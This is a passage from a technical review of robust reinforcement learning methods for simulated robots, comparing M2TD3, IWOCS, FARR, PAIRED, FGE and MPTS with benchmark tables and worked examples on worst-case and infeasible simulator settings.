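This makes the search depend on the critic's accuracy. If the critic has been trained on few episodes with slippery floors, its estimates for them may be wrong and steer the search elsewhere. M2TD3 therefore draws parameters uniformly from the whole range for the first 100,000 steps. After that, it draws them from around the current candidates, with a spread that shrinks over the first half of training. The stored states still come from many settings, so $J$ partly measures the policy's low-friction performance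 in states that it would reach only at high friction.

The policy and the candidate are updated together in small steps, whereas RARL alternates longer phases of training. Tanabe and colleagues show that alternation can fail when each side optimizes fully before the other moves. In their example, one side chooses $x$ to maximize $y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. With $\alpha=4$, the best reply to $y=1$ is $x=2$, the best reply to that is $y=-4$, and the next replies are $-8$ and 16, so the two sides move further and further from the solution. If both instead follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.05, their distance from the solution shrinks by about 8 per cent per step. This explains why the policy and the candidate are updated together, although convergence is not guaranteed for neural networks.

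### Several candidates for the worst setting

A single candidate can get stuck, as WR2L's search can, at a setting where every small change raises the return, even if a distant setting gives a lower return. If the best policy is equally weak at both ends of the range, even a perfect search would have trouble with one candidate, because the candidate would have to keep moving back and forth between them.

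M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst-case simulator setting. Each update trains the policy against the candidate with the lowest value and adjusts only that candidate. M2TD3 replaces a candidate with a random draw if it comes within 0.1 of another, or if it has been the worst in no more than 5 per cent of recent updates. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 1,000, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors are around 100, so the difference between five and ten may be noise. With five candidates, removing the rule that replaces rarely chosen ones reduced the score to 541, while removing the distance rule did not lower it.

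The softer variant, SoftM2TD3, trains the policy on a weighted average over all five candidates. Each weight is the share of recent updates in which that candidate was the worst. If one candidate was the worst in 70 per cent of those updates and another in 30 per cent, the policy maximizes $0.7J_1+0.3J_2$. SoftM2TD3 behaves like M2TD3 when one candidate dominates and like domain randomization when all five are the worst equally often. Because of the averaging, a wrong guess about which setting is worst affects training less.

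### Scores on 19 tasks

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo robots, with one to three uncertain parameters each. They trained ten policies per method and task, for two to five million steps. They tested each policy on every combination of ten evenly spaced values per parameter, or 1,000 settings for three parameters, and averaged 30 episodes at each setting. The worst-case score is the lowest of these averages. The table shows a selection of the results. Domain randomization (DR) is also built on TD3 here.

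| Robot and varied parameters | Worst: M2TD3 | Worst: Soft | Worst: DR | Average: M2TD3 | Average: Soft | Average: DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: torso mass, one leg's mass | 4,130 | 3,920 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 5,560 | 6,320 |
| Half-cheetah: friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 930 | 1,530 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 4,020 | 5,540 |
| Hopper: friction 0.1–3 | 621 | 598 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,670 | 2,570 |
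| Hopper: friction 0.1–2 | 2,880 | 2,230 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 2,440 | 3,440 |
| Inverted pendulum: pole mass | 822 | 653 | 318 | 966 | 917 | 932 |
| Walker: friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 1,940 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,210 | 4,480 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, but a lower average score on 13. The trade-off is attractive on the ant, where M2TD3's average return was 14 per cent lower than domain randomization's and its worst-case return was two and a half times as high.

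On the hopper with the narrower friction range, domain randomization beat M2TD3 on both measures. M2TD3's worst-case score was almost no better than that of ordinary TD3, which scored 2,840 after training only at a friction of 1. The result was similar on the half-cheetah with a narrower range, where domain randomization scored 6,760 and M2TD3 scored 5,270. The domain-randomized policies were better even by the max-min objective, so the problem was that M2TD3 failed to find them, not the objective itself. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of max-min optimization, which matters most when returns vary little across the range and a good average already implies a good minimum. They designed SoftM2TD3 for such cases, but it scored below M2TD3 on both narrow tasks.

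The comparison with RARL needs care because the experiment built RARL on an older algorithm, DDPG, and had its adversary choose parameters instead of forces. A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG beat RARL on all 19 tasks, which supports the argument about optimization. But that version had a lower worst-case score than TD3-based domain randomization on 12 tasks, so changing the base algorithm could outweigh the benefit of worst-case training.

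### IWOCS: one fixed environment at a time

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* describes IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), a four-step loop that never trains a policy and an adversary against each other.

1. Train an ordinary agent in one fixed simulator setting and keep its critic.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest value that any critic collected so far assigns. The current policy picks the action whose lowest value is highest.
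3. Search the whole parameter range for the setting where this policy earns least.
4. Stop if the policy does as well there as its critics predicted. Otherwise add the setting to the list and return to step 1.

IWOCS searches for the policy and the worst-case parameters separately. This is meant to avoid the instability of joint training, in which each side learns while the other keeps changing and both may settle at a point that is not a solution. Each agent learns in a fixed environment. The parameter search is run against a finished policy, so it can use a method that copes with many local minima. The main version uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries a population of settings and concentrates later trials around the worst ones. A second version checks a regular grid.

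The justification for IWOCS relies on a result for rectangular sets. In these sets, the best guaranteed return equals the optimal policy's return in the hardest environment, so solving fixed environments one by one can reach that return. This equality can fail when simulator parameters define the set. Suppose a robot can stop at once for 6 points or walk to a junction, where the left turn earns 10 in setting A and 0 in setting B, and the right turn earns the reverse. An agent trained in either setting values the walk at 10, so the lower of the two values is also 10 and the combined policy walks. Whichever way it then turns, it earns nothing in one of the settings, whereas stopping would have guaranteed 6. IWOCS can't fix this by adding the worst setting to its list, because both settings are already there. A rectangular set would also contain an environment where neither turn earns anything.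 Training there would give the walk a value of 0, so the combined policy would stop. The paper proves that the combined values converge, but not that they converge to the robust optimum.

The one small test of IWOCS used a grid with three windy corridors and 25 possible wind strengths. IWOCS found the worst wind after two iterations and matched exact robust value iteration.

For robots, IWOCS trains each agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. A critic can be badly wrong in states that its agent never visited, so each agent also learns a model that predicts the next state in its own setting. The combined policy ignores an agent's critic whenever that agent's model predicted the latest movement poorly. If no critic remains, it uses a fallback policy trained with domain randomization. Besides detecting unfamiliar states, the prediction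 errors may carry information about the robot's current mass, because a model learned on a light robot will mispredict a heavy one. M2TD3's policy doesn't receive this information.

### Where IWOCS gains and where it doesn't

The IWOCS experiments use the 11 tasks above that have two or three uncertain parameters. The scores for the other methods come from the 2022 paper. On a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the average worst-case scores were 2.04 for IWOCS with the grid, 1.88 for IWOCS with CMA-ES, and 0.70 for domain randomization. IWOCS also had the highest average return on nine tasks, which the IWOCS paper attributes partly to the fallback policy.

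The two hopper tasks account for much of the lead. Without them, the worst-case averages fall to 1.22 with the grid and 1.08 with CMA-ES. The paper also reports the worst-case score of the domain-randomized policy that each run started from, so readers can see how much the incremental search added.

| Robot (number of parameters) | Starting policy | Final IWOCS policy, grid version | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
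| Hopper (2) | 3,350 | 3,358 | 533 |
| Hopper (3) | 1,230 | 1,347 | 284 |
| Walker (2) | 3,770 | 4,100 | 3,140 |
| Half-cheetah (2) | 1,570 | 3,020 | 2,610 |
| Half-cheetah (3) | 280 | 330 | 930 |
| Ant (2) | 500 | 2,270 | 4,130 |

On the hopper with two parameters, IWOCS scored six times as high as M2TD3 before it had added any worst cases, and the search for them then added almost nothing to the score. The base algorithm probably explains much of this lead, since ordinary SAC trained at the reference setting scored 1,400 on the same task, well above M2TD3. The half-cheetah and the ant with two parameters are better evidence for the search, which nearly doubled one score and more than quadrupled the other, though M2TD3 remained far ahead on the ant.

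The methods also used different amounts of simulation. IWOCS divides the usual four or five million training steps among its policies, but this budget excludes the search for worst settings. With the published settings, CMA-ES tests 600 parameter combinations for each of ten thresholds on the prediction error, or 6,000 episodes per iteration. At up to 1,000 steps per episode, each iteration's search could take six million steps, more than all the training. Runs took 36 to 48 hours, roughly twice as long as with plain SAC. The extra simulation is acceptable where it takes little compute, but a comparison with equal total simulation might favour M2TD3 more.

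### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turned these tasks into a public benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same parameters and ranges. It contains six MuJoCo tasks. The table lists the largest set of uncertain parameters for each task, with reference values in brackets.

| Task | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
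|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33) | Front left leg mass 0.01–3 (0.04) | Front right leg mass 0.01–3 (0.06) |
| Half-cheetah | Friction 0.1–4 (0.4) | Torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36) | Back thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3 (1.0) | Torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) |
| Humanoid stand-up | Torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32) | Right foot mass 0.1–5 (1.77) | Left thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) |
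| Inverted pendulum | Pole mass 1–31 (4.9) | Cart mass 1–11 (9.42) | none |
| Walker | Friction 0.1–4 (0.7) | Torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) |

Some of these ranges are very wide. The ant's front left leg can weigh 75 times its reference mass, more than any manufacturing error would cause. The hopper's reference torso mass, 3.53, is above the top of its range.

RRLS adds two functions to the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. `get_params` reads the current simulator parameters and `set_params` changes them. One wrapper calls `set_params` between episodes for domain randomization. Another treats the parameters as an adversary's actions, so the adversary can change them while the agent acts. A third blends an adversary's action into the agent's own. The suite also includes force limits for RARL-style training. Branching from a state would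 also require copying the robot's positions and velocities into a second simulator.

For the published comparison, Zouitine and colleagues trained every method for five million steps on five of the tasks, with three uncertain parameters, ten random seeds and TD3 as the common base. Scores in the table are scaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Task | Worst case: DR | Worst case: RARL | Average: DR | Average: RARL |
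|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| Humanoid stand-up | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score on four of the five tasks, and domain randomization has the best average on all five. RARL improves on ordinary TD3 in the worst case but falls below it on average on three tasks, so its cautious policies get much lower returns in settings that pose no danger.

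The strongest evidence for worst-case training again comes from the ant, where the lowest return was 2,323 with M2TD3 and 20 with domain randomization. The evidence from the other robots is weaker. On the hopper, the two methods differ by 0.14, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.65 and 0.82. On the humanoid, the standard deviations are above 3. On the half-cheetah, domain randomization was slightly ahead, though not significantly. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah stays balanced when its mass or friction changes, so a cautious policy has little advantage.

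The same method can also score very differently in different laboratories. M2TD3's worst-case score on the three-parameter ant was 100 in the 2022 experiments and 2,323 in the shared benchmark, which used the original code and the same parameter ranges. On the half-cheetah, it rose from 930 to 2,032. These changes are larger than many of the differences between methods, and they weaken comparisons such as the one for IWOCS, which takes the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper.

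Part of the problem is that the minimum of many noisy measurements is, on average, lower than the true minimum. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 1,000 at each of 1,000 settings, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 500. An average over 30 episodes then has a standard error of about 91, and the lowest of the 1,000 averages is typically near 700. An erratic policy therefore looks less robust than it is. Measuring the lowest-scoring settings again with fresh episodes would remove most of this bias.

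### Newer comparisons

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared M2TD3 with a method that trains on trajectories from a learned model and collects data only in the nominal environment. When they changed masses, friction and gravity at test time on several of the same robots, their method consistently got higher returns than M2TD3 and a PPO-based version of domain randomization. This is notable because their method never alters the simulator during training. However, M2TD3 did unusually badly, with a return of only 362 on the unperturbed hopper, whereas in the 2022 experiments it averaged over 2,500 across a wide range of frictions. The main experiments stopped after 1.5 million steps, fewer than M2TD3 had in any of its original tests. They also ran the competing model-free methods for three million steps, and their own method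 still matched or beat them on average. They plotted average returns as parameters changed, rather than the lowest return over a joint grid.

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of change. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) includes a broader range of control and robotics tasks than RRLS. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) releases 17 robust algorithms in a common library and tests them on 273 perturbations, including sensor noise, delayed actions and moved goals. The library includes RARL and domain randomization but not M2TD3 or IWOCS, so it provides no new scores for those two. SAC with domain randomization was the strongest method when the dynamics changed.

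Across 220 of the perturbations, the robust methods as a group scored higher than the ordinary ones, on a scale where fixed reference returns mark 0 and 100. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, where an engineer would most want robust training to help. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the gains depend partly on the strength of the underlying learner, as the hopper scores of IWOCS suggest.

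### Robustness within the family and transfer to a real robot

M2TD3 explicitly assumes that the real environment corresponds to some setting in the training range. If it does, the policy's lowest return over the range is a lower bound on its expected return in reality. If no setting reproduces the real robot, the bound doesn't apply.

The scores in the M2TD3, IWOCS and RRLS experiments can't test this assumption, because the researchers trained and tested in the same simulator and over the same parameter ranges. Robust MPO's experiments at least tested the agent on parameter values it had not trained on, and EPOpt's varied a mass that had stayed fixed in training. A high worst-case score on RRLS means that the policy performs well on every tested combination of, say, friction, torso mass and thigh mass in MuJoCo. Transfer to a real system also depends on how close that system is to the simulated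 models, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The two are probably related. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, SAC with domain randomization was also the best method when actions arrived late, although it had trained on varied physical parameters, and changing mass or friction does not reproduce a delay. But robustness to one kind of change can hide another kind of failure. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a drawer, PPO with domain randomization reached 99.6 per cent performance, but every episode exceeded the limit on joint strain. A method designed for safety reached the same performance and stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes. The two policies would have ranked equally on return alone, although the first could have damaged a real arm.

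## Feasible adversarial training: when the hardest settings cannot be solved

A worst-case guarantee covers only the settings in the training range, so a trainer who is unsure about the real task has reason to choose a wide range. But a wide range can include settings in which no policy succeeds, and the worst-case objective then no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

### When every policy has the same worst case

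The walking robot from the friction example at the beginning now has two more slippery floors and a third policy. Policy A walks fast, B walks carefully, and C shuffles without lifting its feet.

| Return at each friction level | High | Medium | Low | Almost none | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Policy C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

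Over the first three floors, the lowest returns of A, B and C are 20, 60 and 10, so the worst-case objective selects B. Adding the almost frictionless floor lowers these to 2, 4 and 8, and the objective selects C. C scores at least 50 points lower than B on every ordinary floor and 4 points higher on the almost frictionless one. If the range also includes the frictionless floor, all three policies have a worst case of 0, so they tie under the objective.

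Training makes this worse, because a method that searches for the most damaging setting will find the unsolvable one and keep the agent there. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose adversary picks an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed. The car loses its grip whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good as any other response. Because the adversary keeps picking the storm, the agent also gets no practice in good weather. Softer objectives, such as EPOpt's CVaR or soft-robust averaging, reduce the problem but still train on unsolvable settings.

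Settings that are merely very hard or unrealistic cause the over-caution of policy C. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helicopter controller that performs worse in real conditions because its adversary can set physically impossible parameters. Agents can also learn poorly in hard settings. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021) trained ordinary agents on two balancing tasks with longer poles than usual. This could help when the test pole was also long, but training with too long a pole lowered performance overall.

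### A penalty for hopeless settings

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, keep the wide range but penalize the adversary for choosing hopeless settings. Their method, FARR, counts a setting as feasible if some policy can earn at least a threshold return $\lambda$ in it:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\lambda}=\{\,p\in U:\;\max_{\pi}J(\pi,p)\ge\lambda\,\}.$$

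Each setting's maximum can come from a different policy. In the friction table, the best returns are 100, 90, 60, 8 and 0, so with $\lambda=50$ the first three floors are feasible.

FARR then changes the score that the adversary tries to minimize:

$$J^{\lambda}(\pi,p)=\begin{cases}J(\pi,p) & \text{if } p\in\mathcal{F}^{\lambda},\\ C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large positive number. With $C=500$, the last two columns of the table become 500 for every policy. The adversary avoids them, the lowest scores return to 20, 60 and 10, and the objective selects B again. Lanier and colleagues prove that if $C$ exceeds every achievable return and at least one setting is feasible, any equilibrium of the penalized game is also an equilibrium of the game without the infeasible settings. The trainer doesn't have to know in advance which settings those are.

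No formula gives the game's solution, so FARR uses a method called policy space response oracles (PSRO) to build it from a growing collection of policies and settings. Each round of PSRO has four steps.

1. Train a new policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the adversary's current mix of settings.
2. Draw three new settings at random. For each one, train a separate evaluator policy in that setting alone, and use its return to judge whether the setting is feasible.
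3. Run every policy in every setting and enter the returns in a table, with $C$ in place of the return wherever the setting is infeasible.
4. Find a mix of policies and a mix of settings such that neither side could gain by changing its own mix (a Nash equilibrium). The mix of settings goes into the next round.

The finished agent draws one policy from its mix at the start of each episode. Like EPOpt, FARR only needs the trainer to set parameters between episodes, but it uses a lot of simulation. Three of the four training runs in each round are used only to judge feasibility. On the half-cheetah, each run took 7 million steps, so one round used about 28 million, whereas M2TD3's entire training took two to five million. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that drawing new settings at random is a limitation, which FARR shares with EPOpt.

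### Lava World and three robots

The first test, Lava World, is a five-by-five grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent cannot see the goal, and it loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal or has taken 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With $\lambda=-10$, only goals on the platform are feasible.

If the goal is in the lava, an agent that searches the platform until time runs out loses 20 points, so it does better to jump straight in. The max-min agent learned to do this. So did the agent trained with domain randomization, because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR's agent searched the platform and had the best worst-case return over the reachable goals. When the agent, adversary and evaluator all learned at the same time instead of through PSRO, FARR did not converge, and its worst-case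 return never rose above −9.

Lanier and colleagues then tested FARR on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. At every step, the simulator pushed the torso horizontally with a force drawn from a probability distribution, and the adversary chose that distribution's two shape parameters. It did not change masses or friction. Some of these distributions make progress almost impossible. The feasibility thresholds were −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for the half-cheetah and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two robots. To find out which settings were actually feasible, they trained seven policies at each of 121 parameter combinations, or 847 policies per robot.

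FARR produced robust policies at every threshold, while max-min training consistently failed because its adversary chose pushes that no policy could withstand. Domain randomization did well on the hopper at a threshold of 600, but for most other thresholds its policies failed under some feasible distribution of pushes.

FARR had an advantage in this comparison because it receives the threshold that defines the test settings as an input, and domain randomization does not. The experiments show that FARR can use a correct threshold, but not whether it beats a trainer who uses the same knowledge to narrow the range by hand, which would be practical with only two parameters.

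### Who sets the threshold

In the friction table, any threshold above 8 and up to 60 selects policy B. A threshold of 5 includes the almost frictionless floor, so the objective again selects the over-cautious policy C. A threshold of 70 excludes the low-friction floor, where the best possible return is 60, and the objective selects policy A, which earns only 20 on that floor. A threshold that is too high therefore removes protection in difficult but solvable settings, where robust training can help most.

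Lanier and colleagues recommend setting the threshold to the lowest average return that an optimal agent would get across the conditions it will meet in use. Sometimes the task determines this number. For example, a warehouse robot can only be useful if a path to the shelf exists, and any completed delivery may earn some minimum reward. The threshold is harder to set for a walking robot, because the trainer would have to know how well the best possible policy walks on the worst real floor. FARR requires knowledge of achievable returns instead of masses and friction, and an engineer may well know less about the returns. Lanier and colleagues argue that one number is still easier to tune than dozens of ranges. But tuning it requires some way to tell a good value from a bad one, and their experiments consider only cases in which the task determines the threshold.

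Grand-Clément describes an uncertainty set as a collection of plausible transition models, but a feasible setting need not be plausible. A robot might manage to walk with a leg many times its normal mass, so FARR would keep that setting even though no factory would build such a leg. A floor covered in oil is realistic but might defeat every policy, so FARR would drop it. Dropping it does no harm if all failures are equally bad. But if falling over damages the robot and standing still doesn't, the policy's behavior on that floor still matters, and the reward or the threshold has to reflect the difference.

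### Regret instead of low return

A setting can also be judged by how much the agent misses there. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, have the adversary maximize regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{p\in U}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',p)-J(\pi,p)\Big].$$

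On the frictionless floor, the best return is 0 and every policy earns 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that floor. Across all five floors, the largest regrets are 40 for A, 30 for B and 90 for C, so minimizing the largest regret selects B without any threshold.

The best achievable return is unknown during training, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents play several episodes in each environment the adversary creates. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary earns the most by creating the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve and the main agent cannot. The environments therefore become harder as the main agent improves.

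Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap in return between success and failure exceeds the spread of returns within each. Max-min may not select such a policy. In one of their examples, one policy earns 0 in both settings, and another earns 100 in one setting and −1 in the other. Max-min selects the first policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1.

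In the main experiment, the adversary placed a start, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid, and the researchers tested the agents on layouts designed by hand. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a harder maze in 18 per cent. Max-min agents solved them in 10 and 0 per cent, and domain randomization solved neither. In a hopper experiment, the adversary added torques at the joints, and its permitted strength rose over 300 iterations until it equalled the robot's own. The max-min agent's return then fell to zero and stayed there, while the PAIRED agent kept learning and coped better with changed mass and friction. The hopper experiment shows what happens without a sensible limit on the adversary, but it doesn't show that regret would beat max-min with a well-chosen limit.

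Minimizing regret doesn't guarantee a high lowest return. If policy A earned 35 on the low-friction floor instead of 20, its largest regret would be 25, below B's 30. Minimizing regret would then select A, even though B would earn at least 60 on all three ordinary floors. Trainers may accept this if they are worried about missed opportunities, but probably not if they are worried about breaking the robot.

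The estimate also fails if the antagonist can't solve anything. When Dennis and colleagues tried another way for the adversary to place blocks, the average length of the paths agents learned to solve fell from about 15 to about 2. They suspect that the untrained adversary mostly produced impossible mazes, so both agents failed, the regret was zero, and neither the agents nor the adversary learned. PAIRED therefore still needs a range of settings in which random choices are solvable reasonably often.

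### Averaging over several adversaries

Dong and colleagues train the agent against a group of $m$ adversaries and maximize its average return against the $k$ that reduce its return most. Suppose the agent's returns against five adversaries are 0, 40, 60, 80 and 90, and no policy can score above 0 against the first. The max-min score is then 0 whatever the agent does. The average over the worst three is about 33, and the agent can raise it by improving against the second and third.

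The adversaries apply forces to the robot, as in RARL. Only the worst $k$ adversaries learn in each round, and the agent then trains against the worst $k$ of the updated group. The table gives normalized returns, first without disturbance and then against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy.

| Robot and test | Ordinary training | One adversary (RARL) | Average over all adversaries | Average over the worst $k$ |
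|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Training against the worst $k$ gave the best result against a new adversary on every robot, and it barely reduced performance when there was no adversary. Some results vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.44 for the undisturbed walker.

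The method protects against over-caution less reliably than these scores suggest. Dong and colleagues prove that for $k=1$, a group of learning adversaries has the same solution as a single one. The argument extends to any $k$, because if every adversary finds the most damaging behaviour, they all become identical and the average over the worst $k$ equals the minimum. Averaging helps only while the adversaries differ, and the objective doesn't keep them different. If disturbances the agent can't overcome are easy to find, several adversaries may find them. The experiments don't test this, because the adversaries followed RARL's set-up, in which the agent could still learn.

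### Policies that infer the setting

Settings can also conflict even when each is solvable alone. In the junction example from the discussion of IWOCS, a robot must turn left in one setting and right in the other. FARR would count both as feasible because it trains a separate evaluator in each, but if a policy cannot tell the settings apart, neither turn works in both.

Yu and colleagues argue that a single worst-case policy is suboptimal for this reason. A policy that knew the parameters could act as the best specialist in each setting. In the friction table it would earn 100, 90, 60, 8 and 0, which matches or beats A, B and C on every floor. A robot usually can't measure friction directly, but its recent observations and actions contain evidence about friction. Similarly, if a push moves a cart less than expected, the cart is probably heavy. Yu and colleagues therefore add a recurrent network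 to soft actor-critic. The network processes the last ten steps of observations and actions one step at a time.

During training, an adversary changes one parameter to between two thirds and one and a half times its normal value. It tries 20 random values and favours those that alter the next observation most, which requires a simulator that can run each value from the same state. For simulators that can't do this, Yu and colleagues describe a version that favours values far from the current one. At least 40 steps pass between changes, so the agent has time to work out the new value.

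The agent with memory did best on the pendulum, cart-pole and hopper. On the walker, its performance fell as the torso became heavier, and a memoryless agent with the same adversarial training did better. The optimality argument applies to a policy that knows the parameters, and the walker result suggests that ten steps of history may not always be enough to replace that knowledge. The agent also has to act before it has any evidence about the parameters, which is a serious problem if it falls in its first steps on ice.

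A policy with memory can shuffle on ice and still walk fast elsewhere, which removes much of the cause of over-caution. Memory doesn't help with a hopeless setting, where this policy also earns 0 and every policy still has the same max-min score.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Task Sequence*, Li, Tian and colleagues combine a shorter memory, limited to the previous state and action, with a selection of manageable settings. They call a setting feasible if the current policy's return there falls within a band around its recent average. The lower limit is between 50 and 100 per cent of that average, and the upper limit is between 100 and 150 per cent. Their hopper scored 1,503 against a trained adversary, compared with 904 for the best competing method. Removing the memory lowered performance in a car-racing task. This definition doesn't require an estimate of the best achievable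 return, but the agent gets no direct training on a solvable setting if its return there stays below the band. The objective is also an average, so it gives no worst-case guarantee.

### Learning which settings are solvable

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), a method from So and colleagues, avoids the return threshold in tasks with a definite failure, such as a collision. Someone still has to define failure, but that is usually easier than estimating the best achievable return. FGE assumes that the same actions in the same setting always have the same result, so one safe episode proves that a setting is solvable. A crash doesn't prove that the setting is unsolvable, because a better policy might have avoided it.

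FGE trains a classifier on this uneven evidence. It keeps every setting that any earlier policy solved as a reliable positive example, even if the current policy fails there. It then draws training settings from three sources: the original distribution, settings that the classifier still labels unsolvable, and solved settings where the current policy does badly. FGE therefore keeps returning to settings that no policy has solved yet, whereas FARR can wrongly exclude a setting because its evaluator fails to learn it.

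In one task a hopper must avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. As the policy mastered the flat ground, FGE shifted about a third of its training episodes to the gap, and the hopper eventually learned to recover there. Across the tasks, FGE's policies covered over 50 per cent more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method in a comparison that included FARR, PAIRED, RARL and domain randomization. The researchers counted a setting as solvable if any of the tested methods solved it, so settings that none of them solved did not affect the main safety scores.

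FGE's policy receives the parameters as an input, which removes the conflict between settings but requires a robot that can measure or estimate them. Chance events would also make the classifier less reliable, because a single safe episode could be luck. Because FGE never proves that a setting is unsolvable, it continues to use some of its training on settings that no policy can solve.

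## Predicting which settings are hard before simulating them

Feasibility-Guided Exploration uses the results of past episodes to predict which settings a policy can solve. A trainer can use similar results to predict which settings are hard and simulate only those. This would avoid most of the simulation in methods like EPOpt.

### The cost of finding the worst tenth

EPOpt updates its policy on only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of simulated episodes, so an update on $B$ episodes requires simulating $B/\varepsilon$. With $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the trainer simulates 100 episodes per update and discards 90. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, 200 updates discard 18 million steps, several times the number M2TD3 used for its entire training. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the trainer simulates 200 episodes and discards 190. WR2L avoids this random sampling by using a gradient search, but the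 search needs many perturbed runs.

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes MPTS, a method that replaces most of these runs with predictions. The team first posted the method in 2025. Each round has four steps.

1. Fit a small neural network, the predictor, to the settings and returns from the last batch.
2. Draw a pool of random candidate settings and predict the policy's return in each, without simulating any of them.
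3. Select the $B$ candidates with the highest scores, which combine predicted difficulty and uncertainty.
4. Run the policy in those settings. Use the episodes to update the policy, and pass the returns to the predictor for the next round.

The first batch is random because the predictor has no data yet. After that, a batch of ten takes ten simulated episodes, however large the pool is.

### The predictor and its score

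The predictor has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the latest batch as pairs of a setting and its loss, which here is the negative return. It processes each pair separately and averages the results, so the order of the pairs makes no difference. From this average it computes a normal distribution over a short vector $z$, which summarizes how the current policy performs across the range of settings. The decoder takes one sample of $z$ and a candidate setting $p$, and outputs a predicted loss.

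Different draws of $z$ give different predictions for the same setting. Their mean $m(p)$ measures how hard the setting appears to be, and their standard deviation $\sigma(p)$ measures how uncertain the prediction is. In the domain-randomization experiments, the score is

$$m(p)+5\,\sigma(p).$$

Suppose one setting has a predicted return of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and another has a predicted return of 150 with a standard deviation of 20. Their scores are $-100+25=-75$ and $-150+100=-50$. MPTS selects the second setting, although it is probably easier, because the policy may do much worse there than predicted.

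After each batch, the predictor's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_t}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log P(\ell_i\mid p_i,z)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss observed in setting $p_i$ and $q_t$ is the encoder's bell curve for batch $t$. The first term is larger when the predictions are more accurate. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalize a summary that differs greatly from the previous one. The predictor can therefore follow the policy as it improves without one unusual batch changing its predictions completely.

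Selecting settings before running them also reduces EPOpt's problem with unlucky episodes, because the policy learns from both good and bad episodes in each setting that MPTS selects. An unlucky episode can still raise the predicted difficulty of nearby settings in the next round.

### Why the hardest predictions make a poor batch

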